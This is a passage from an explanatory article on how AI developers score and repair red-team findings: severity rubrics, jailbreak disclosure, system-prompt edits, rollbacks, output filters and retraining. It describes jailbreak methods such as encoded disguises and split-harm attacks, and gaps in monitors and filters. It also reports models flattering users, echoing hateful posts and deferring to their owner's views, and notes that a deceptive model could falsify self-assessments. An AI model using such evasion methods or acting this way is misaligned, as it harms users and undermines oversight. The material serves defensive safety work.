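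If severity is always scored against the tools available at the time, the baseline can shift and let risk build up gradually. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline would prevent it and make ratings comparable over time, but it could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum left the choice open. A developer could score each finding against both the tools of a fixed date and today's tools. The current score would show whether a fix still helps, and the gap between the two would show how far the baseline had moved.

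### Faults with no attacker

The shop's finding doesn't fit these criteria. Nobody is attacking the assistant, so there is no technique to discover or weaponize. Any cleaning guide warns against mixing such products, so a rater who applied Anthropic's rule outside hacking would find no capability gain and rate toxic gas in a customer's bathroom as informational. Capability gain measures how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm, but this customer wants a clean floor and is in danger because they don't know the products are unsafe to mix.

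CVSS is no better, because it rates damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, points out in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that a model which produces hateful language on demand has damaged none of these. It argues that such faults need a rating that considers the deployment and the harm to people, to the brand and to the company's standing with regulators. That makes sense for a company, but it lets embarrassment affect the score again. The shop would do better to record harm to its reputation separately, because otherwise the rude poem might take priority over the toxic gas.

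There have been broader attempts to score severity. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. It includes faults such as misaligned agents and poisoned training data, but focuses mainly on agent security. *AIRA-F* focuses more directly on psychological manipulation and unintended harm, especially to children and vulnerable people. Its author, who has a medical background, came across a serious filter failure as an ordinary user, reported it, and heard nothing from the vendor for weeks. The proposal is a layman's first attempt, useful mainly for naming harms that the security scales omit.

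Without a settled scale, a developer can estimate the harm directly by multiplying the number of people who will ask the question by the failure rate, then by the share who will act on the answer. If 2,000 customers a month ask the shop's assistant about stubborn stains, a failure rate of 1.5 percent means 30 dangerous answers. If one customer in ten follows the advice, three people a month will fill a room with toxic gas. Most shopkeepers could then judge how bad each case would be without a rubric.

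A partial fix is worth much more for an accident than for an attack. An attacker can repeat a 1.5 percent attack until it works, so halving the success rate only slows them down. But a customer who runs into the problem by accident asks only once, so halving the rate halves the number of people in danger.

Averages can still hide the worst cases. The flattering version of GPT‑4o probably did little harm in most conversations, but it reached a great many people, and endorsing the impulses of someone in a crisis could be disastrous. Advice about self-harm is similar, since the danger depends mostly on who is asking. For such faults, it makes sense to rate the harm to the most vulnerable group likely to use the product and to estimate that group's size separately. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that a single set of criteria for jailbreak tests fits some harms badly. Truthfulness, for example,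 is irrelevant to hate speech.

### Who decides

At present, the developer usually applies the severity scale. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, pays outsiders for jailbreaks of its filters, but only those that Anthropic judges, by its "sole criteria and discretion", to reveal substantial harmful information. Anthropic bases the payment on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

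Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to this arrangement. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In its experience, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Their severity rubrics are secret and differ between companies, so a top-severity finding at one may hardly count at another. Barton-Cooper once sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

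They also think that developers have a motive to rate findings too low. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record of a severe fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. These incentives don't prove that any particular rating was wrong. Outside testers have incentives too, since a severe finding earns them a larger bounty and more attention. Independent grading would also bring work to organisations like Gleave's.

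The developers' case rests partly on information that testers lack. A tester sees the model's answer, while the developer also knows which filters were on, what its policy permits, and whether monitoring would have led to a ban. Because Anthropic knew its own policy, it could judge that one of the breaks Trajectory Labs reported was permitted security work. Testers might call that contesting severity, but the judgment may still have been correct. Developers also have a reason to keep their rubrics secret, because a rubric precise enough to grade an answer about a biological weapon could show an attacker what a good answer contains. The developer also has to make the repair, and an outsider who sets the deadline doesn't know what the work will involve.

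Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that such faults need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google therefore relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer.

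Their proposal would let developers grade findings, but each developer would publish its rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics. Later, a clearinghouse would grade reports from all companies by one standard, tell every affected developer at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has done similar work since 1988. Resilient Cyber also proposes that an outside body control the severity scale, preferably OWASP. Resilient Cyber's author helped to found OWASP's scoring project.

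An appeal would have to cover the score on each axis. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating applies only after the scores are added up, so it can't stop a developer from scoring an axis too low. A developer who scores the capability gain at zero ends the process at CJS-0 without breaking any rule. A second rater who scored the finding before seeing the developer's numbers would be a better safeguard, and any disagreement between the two would also show how uncertain the estimate is.

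Some developers accept outside scrutiny in principle. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for testing by companies, independent assessors and governments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. If the same approach applied to red-team findings, the shop would judge the rude poem itself, and a possible CJS-4 would go to someone else for a second opinion. In practice, the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

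Disclosure rules determine whether outsiders can check a severity rating. Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids disclosure without consent, even after a fix, so an outsider who disagrees with a rating there needs Anthropic's permission to dispute it in public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5, since the risks in biology are hardly smaller than those in hacking.

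## Changing the system prompt or rolling back the model

The toxic-gas finding is severe and urgent, so the shop wants something in place tonight. It can add an instruction to the assistant's system prompt or switch the assistant back to an earlier version of the model, neither of which requires training.

### How an added instruction works

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. The shop's software puts the system prompt before every customer's message, so adding a line to the prompt changes the odds of every word in the answer, starting with the next request. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the prompt of its "Ask Grok" feature repeatedly in one week in July 2025.

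Developers train models to give these instructions priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a ranking that puts system messages first, then messages from the company that builds the product, then messages from users. The shop's new line should therefore outrank anything a customer types. Training makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, and OpenAI noted that the faster version of GPT‑5 had got worse at following the ranking.

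The effect also varies between models. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and an instruction that altered only the first and last few layers would be easy to bypass with a clever input. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared the internal activity of 17 models and found that system prompts alter particular layers. The further a prompt's influence reached into the model, the more it tended to change behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76.

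### What it costs

The model processes the whole system prompt on every request, and hosts usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. A 30-word line adds about 40 tokens per request, a negligible cost for a shop with 2,000 questions a month, but the cost grows as more lines are added. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which are sent with every session, at 3,500 words.

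A new line can also clash with an old one. If the shop's prompt already asks the assistant to suggest products that go well together, the two instructions conflict on exactly the dangerous question. Rewording the old line might work better than adding a new one.

A prompt change can also interfere with harmless requests. "Never discuss combining products" would stop the bad advice, but it could also stop the assistant from warning a customer who asks whether two products are safe to mix. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) cautions that a model with too narrow a prompt may handle unexpected requests badly. *Remediation Guidance*, from the security vendor Lakera, offers a sample prompt that confines a support assistant to the company's products and services. An assistant that took this too literally might turn away someone who has already breathed the fumes. The shop would do better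 to tell the assistant to recommend one product at a time and to warn anyone who mentions using both.

### Measurements of safety prompts

Abdulkadir searched for the best combination of prompts and filter settings for the small Mistral model mentioned earlier, without changing the model itself. Two of the four safety reminders concerned jailbreaks and two concerned malware. Each reminder could be included or left out, and the filter could be off or set to one of two blocking thresholds, which gave 48 configurations. Abdulkadir tested each one on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless questions. The table shows the share of exchanges that a classifier marked as harmful.

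| Test set | No safeguards | Reminders only | Filter, with or without reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 48% | 44–60% | 38–54% |
| Known jailbreaks | 98% | 96–100% | 88–94% |
| Harmless questions | 42% | 32–54% | 16–40% |

With 50 requests per set, a rate of 48 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. Eight of the 15 reminder combinations scored worse on malware than no reminder, but chance could easily explain that.

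Abdulkadir treats the bottom row as a stand-in for excessive caution, but the row doesn't count refusals, so a model that politely refused every harmless question could get a perfect score. The study also concludes that reminders and a filter together handle harmless questions better than a filter alone. The best combination scored 16 percent and the best filter alone scored 22 percent, a difference of three answers. Adding all four reminders to that filter left the score at 22 percent.

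A bigger doubt about the marking is that the classifier reads the request together with the answer, so it may have marked a request for malware as harmful even when the answer was a refusal. The same classifier served as filter and judge, so few harmful exchanges should have remained once it had replaced the answers it considered harmful. Yet with the lower blocking threshold and no reminders, it still marked 44 percent of the malware exchanges as harmful. If it was counting refusals as harmful, it would also have missed refusals that the reminders produced, and the reminders may have worked better than they appear to in the table.

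Abdulkadir also used an optimisation program to search for a good configuration without trying all 48. It ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each set, then retested the best five in full. The results were about as good as the full search's and took an eighth of the time. The program gave each kind of attack 40 percent of the weight, and harmless questions and speed 10 percent each. A business whose main risk comes from ordinary questions would need very different weights.

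Newer models respond much more strongly to instructions, at least on faults of manner such as flattery. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user to press eight recent models, over five exchanges, to endorse mistakes or give unearned praise. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced flattery in all eight. GPT‑6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent.

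The same instruction made the models colder. In conversations designed to test how they treated the user's feelings and choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent and Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. They typically failed by ignoring or misrepresenting a worry the user had shared. A test that measured only flattery would have missed this. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, and tried it on four of the models. It cut flattery by roughly half or more without making any of them colder. They tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. The simulated users were also persistent but didn't use jailbreaks, which are a harder test.

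### GPT‑4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI both changed the system prompt and rolled back the model to deal with the flattering version of GPT‑4o. Before release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but flattery wasn't on their list of things to check, and no release test measured it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released the model. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

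One change in the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in a product with 500 million weekly users.

The software developer Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the Sunday-night change. An instruction to match the user's "vibe" had been replaced with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old wording, but the company later confirmed that it was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. A prompt change can therefore reduce a fault that the prompt did not cause, so if the shop's new line works, that won't show where the bad advice came from.

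OpenAI carried out the rollback gradually to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The rollback may not have removed the whole problem. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming the "last couple of" updates, which suggests that the version before the withdrawn one was already too agreeable. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use.

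OpenAI made the lasting repair through training. For GPT‑5, it scored answers for flattery in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT‑4o to 0.052 for the faster version of GPT‑5. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. OpenAI said it retrained the model because system prompts are easy to modify but affect answers less than post-training does.

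OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Behaviour or personality problems could now block a launch even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, went wrong at least three times in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. Early on 14 May, somebody changed its prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a streaming service's name or a baseball player's salary. xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person responsible had got around the company's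 review process, and xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI said it would publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

The damage was worse in July, when a software update on the night of the 7th brought back a set of old instructions and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then experimented with the instructions and found three passages responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.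 In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation would be harmless in most conversations, so testing it only on polite ones would not have revealed the problem.

xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganised the software that had brought them back. Its account may be incomplete, however. Over the preceding holiday weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, xAI had also told Grok in its published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive on 8 July. The three passages in the apology don't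 include the one about politically incorrect claims, and outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected that the new model, Grok 4, was at fault. She expected a real fix to require retraining and called prompt edits and filters "Band-Aids". xAI's explanation contradicts her about the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4 did have a different fault that fits her description. When people asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned itself with that. xAI added a line requiring "independent analysis", which Willison found in the published prompt. The prompt also included a statement that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s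 views* (2025).

### When an instruction is enough

If an instruction caused the fault, changing it is the direct repair, however serious the harm. In other cases, adding an instruction can be enough when the harm is mild and nobody is trying to bring the fault back. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, in which the company's models had developed a tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had already started training GPT‑5.5 when it found the cause, so it added an instruction against mentioning such creatures to Codex. The tendency is still in the weights, and users can bring it back with a short command that removes the instruction, but this hardly matters because the metaphors are mostly harmless.

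An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model disregards an instruction in the system prompt, and can often extract the prompt and read what it forbids. Willison's comparison depended on a system prompt leaked this way. Against a jailbreak for malware or weapons, adding a line to the prompt is only a temporary measure until a filter or retraining is ready.

Nobody is attacking the shop, but the harm is serious. If its new line cut the bad advice by nine tenths, about as much as the accuracy prompt cut Astra's flattery, the estimated three cases of toxic gas a month would fall to about one every three or four months. The line is well worth adding tonight, but the shop will need to do more.

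### When to roll back

Rollback is the better choice when the fault appeared with an update, the earlier version passes the same test, and the cause is unknown or involves several changes. It undoes every change at once, so the developer doesn't have to find out which one was responsible. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT‑4o while it was still working out how the new reward, memory and other changes had combined. The drawback is losing whatever the update improved, including any fixes for jailbreaks. A company that rents its model also needs the host to keep the older version available. Developers can roll back prompts too, as xAI did in May, if someone has kept the old text.

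Rolling back the model doesn't help if the older version has the same fault. After GPT‑5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent, and GPT‑5.4 brought a bigger increase. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Training had spread the habit to answers without that personality. Returning from GPT‑5.5 to GPT‑5.4 would at best have reduced the habit, and rolling back far enough to remove it would have meant giving up several generations of improvements. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, changes that could help later models but not existing ones.

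If the previous version of the shop's model gave another three dangerous answers, that would rule out a rollback, but 200 clean answers would be only weak evidence that the older version is safer.

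## Adding or retraining a filter

The new line in the system prompt helps only when the assistant follows it, but an output filter can stop a bad answer either way. The shop could set up a crude filter in an evening, but one that catches most wordings of the dangerous advice without also blocking the safety warnings takes more work.

### From a finding to a filter update

The first step is to write a rule stating what to block and what to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic trained filters from such a document, which they call a constitution. In their chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. They consider the harmless list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The shop's rule could block any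 answer that recommends using the two products together or in quick succession, but allow warnings against mixing them and advice to use either one alone.

Hacking is harder to divide into uses to allow and uses to block, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic wants the filter on Claude Fable 5 to block ransomware outright and allow debugging. Anthropic also blocks exploit writing, though professional testers need exploits, until it has better ways to identify those testers. Scanning public systems falls between ransomware and debugging, and the filter blocks much of it as a precaution.

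The developer next has to generate more examples, because three bad answers are far too few to train on. Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write requests in every category of the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They removed accidental refusals, then expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and mixed in ordinary harmless requests. The shop would need many versions of the bad advice and at least as many harmless look-alikes. The most useful look-alikes are warnings that name both products, because a crude filter would block them.

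The developer then fine-tunes a small language model to score each text for harm. Anthropic first tried models that were only prompted to act as filters, but Sharma and colleagues prefer fine-tuned ones because they cost less to run and let the developer correct particular weaknesses. A company with no training data may do better to prompt a general model than to use a ready-made filter. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised filters then on the market, which recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes missed nearly all harmful questions asked directly.

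An output filter often has to assess an unfinished answer, because most assistants display their text as they write it. Anthropic's filter updates its score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. Training such a filter is awkward because each training label applies to a whole answer. Suppose two answers both begin by telling the customer to spray the first product on the tiles, but one then says to rinse and the other says to add the second product. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50 percent, although the opening is harmless.

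Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with this in one part of Anthropic's newer system by averaging the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. They also gave each position t in the text a training weight proportional to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that look harmless then have almost no effect on training, and a confident false alarm is penalized heavily. The shop's answers are short, so it has the simpler option of holding each one back until the filter has read all of it.

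The finished filter needs testing on examples it was not trained on, preferably from another source. Anthropic's nuclear weapons filter shows why the source matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the US nuclear security agency spent a year red-teaming and drew up a list of signs of a worrying conversation. Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on the list both to train the filter and to test it, then started running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic. Anthropic reports that in the test, the filter caught almost 95 percent of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations may be harder to classify because, unlike the test prompts, they aren't based on the list.

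A cautious developer first runs the filter in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without blocking anything, to see how many customers it would have turned away. The developer also needs to test how the filter is installed. In Anthropic's first large test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged the answer.

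### Setting the blocking threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. For a large service, even a tiny false positive rate affects many people. The table assumes 10 million harmless requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones, all of which the filter catches.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful share of everything blocked |
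|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 101 |

Even at the lowest rate, most of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are rare. Banning an account after a single block would therefore be a mistake.

The right threshold depends on the harm. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Soon after the launch in June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filter passed the question to a weaker model. Fable 5 later answered the same question normally. Passing a request to a weaker model inconveniences an innocent user less than refusing it, so a wide margin is easier to tolerate.

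The shop can tolerate a low threshold. With 2,000 questions a month, a false positive rate of 1 percent would affect 20 customers, and the website could give them a phone number.

Changing the threshold can also make a filter look better than it is. A developer could halve an attack's success rate by blocking far more text of every kind, without making the filter any better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared their filters at matched settings, mostly with thresholds that would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

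### Anthropic's filters, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, were a pair of filters, one for requests and one for answers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

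A later, more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent in automated tests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised the share of live traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

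Further attacks exposed a flaw in the design. Because each filter read only one side of the conversation, an attacker could disguise the harm so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous alone. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack, but only to 49 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about that difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

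Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50 percent more computation than the old pair, so they put a lighter filter in front of it. This first filter refuses nothing itself but passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier, which decides. If the first filter uses an amount of computation a per request, the classifier uses b, and a share f of requests reaches the classifier, the average per request is a + f × b. In their first version, a was about a third of b and f about a tenth, so the average was 0.43b. The first filter accounted for 77 percent of that, so any further saving had to come mainly from it.

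They replaced it with a probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second check, and the verdict combines the probe's score, weighted at 55 percent, with the separate filter's. The probe and the filter together caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. Their scores were less alike than those of two separate filters, so one could often catch what the other missed.

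The table gives the results for all four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computation, relative to the old pair | Attack attempts | High-risk breaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
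| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1 percent as much as running Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk break and no universal jailbreak. At the old pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four high-risk breaks on average, with about a one in nine chance of one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed over time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though this took great effort and automated tools.

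Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of early 2025, a drop of 87 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair for their comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before the new design. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate would be a little lower.

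### Learning from one example

These filters were trained on large collections of attacks, but after a new red-team finding a developer may have only one example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can generalise from one example. They took one successful attack from each of six known jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at a range of other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned an existing input filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate near its old level.

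On average across three protected models, the updated filter cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6 percent when they used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent when they used altered versions that the filter hadn't trained on. Adding all the imitations to the original training examples lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

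Peng and colleagues also tried having a model write text patterns to block. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on the altered versions. Likewise, if a shop blocked a list of phrases, the next customer would probably get the same advice in different words.

The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody tried to beat the filter after it was updated. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method might design attacks around it. They add that fast repairs only help if the developer notices attacks quickly and each failure does limited harm. Repairing the filter afterwards is not enough if a single answer could cause a disaster.

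In 2026 Anthropic ran a different test, comparing an automated red-teaming system with people who had entered the company's bounties for breaking its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Developers can use such a system to find gaps before release. But if attackers build one too, they may have already switched to a new attack by the time developers finish a filter update that takes a week.

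### Flagging a conversation after the answer

Some filters read the conversation after the model has answered and flag it for later review instead of blocking it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude does the checking. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the processed conversation is still in memory and the assessment is only a few tokens long.

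On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both miss.

At 10 million harmless conversations a day, a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alarms. Blocking those conversations would anger customers, but logging them is tolerable because nobody has to read every entry. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. One customer's account contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National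 Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The same system is poor at blocking attacks. According to 凤凰网, it would only lower their success rate from 79 to 54 percent. Attackers learn from each block that their last wording failed, so they can keep changing it until one works. They learn nothing from a silent flag. Flagging also lets the developer look for patterns across many requests, including the kind that Trajectory Labs used against Fable 5.1, where Anthropic's policy allowed each individual request. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a version for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep. This version searches for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

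A filter that flags silently lets the harmful answer reach the user. That may be acceptable when an attacker needs weeks of help, since the developer can close the account before the work is finished. It works badly for the shop, whose customer may already be on the way to the bathroom to act on the answer, though a quick flag would still let the shop send a correction.

Claude learned self-assessment from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may share that model's blind spots. A model that deceived its user could also give a false assessment.

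### Patches and redesigns after government testing

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they responded to attacks by CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government testers. Some findings needed only a patch, but for others the companies had to retrain filters or rebuild part of the system. The table draws on Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's account.

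| Company | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompt injections that got past early filters entirely | Patched the weaknesses |
| Anthropic | Requests disguised by encoding | Improved the filters' detection of disguised text |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the standard checks | Restructured the safeguards |
| OpenAI | Routes by which harmful material could enter or leave without any check | Changed the product's configuration |
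| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |

Anthropic could have patched only the universal jailbreak. It chose a redesign instead because it saw the attack as one of a class, and further patches would have fixed those attacks one at a time. The announcement doesn't describe the new structure, but the exchange classifier, which Anthropic published four months later, addresses a similar weakness. OpenAI's unchecked routes needed a different repair, because training a filter doesn't help with text that never reaches it.

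OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI between May and August 2025. The teams met about once a week, and the testers attacked each strengthened version. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the testers help that ordinary attackers lack, including models without some or all of their safeguards and details of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic also showed them the filters' scores. This help makes flaws much easier to find, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how often an outsider would succeed.

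Both governments' testers endorse the work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the unusually deep access, and NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, refers to "concrete security improvements". But neither company gave success rates from before and after its repairs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

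### What filters leave unprotected

A filter can only classify text it can interpret. If the protected model can interpret a code that the filter can't, a user can exchange harmful material with the model without being blocked. This gap between model and filter tends to widen when a developer upgrades the model and keeps the old filter. Probes help because they read the model's internal state, though Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

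A filter that performs well in tests still gives no protection where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted them. People who run private copies of an open-weight model can also leave the filter out.

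A filter also doesn't change how the model itself tends to respond. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30 percent of the requests it had identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. An outside filter can act on that recognition when the model doesn't. But the shop's assistant would still write the same dangerous advice behind its filter. If the shop used the same model on its telephone line without the filter, callers would get that advice as often as the testers did.

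## Retraining the model

The shop's new instruction and output filter only suppress the assistant's tendency to recommend the toxic mixture. Retraining can remove that tendency from every product that uses the model.

### From a finding to training data

As with a filter, the developer has to expand the three recorded failures into a larger training set, this time with the answers the model should give.

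| Examples | In the shop's case | Likely result of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
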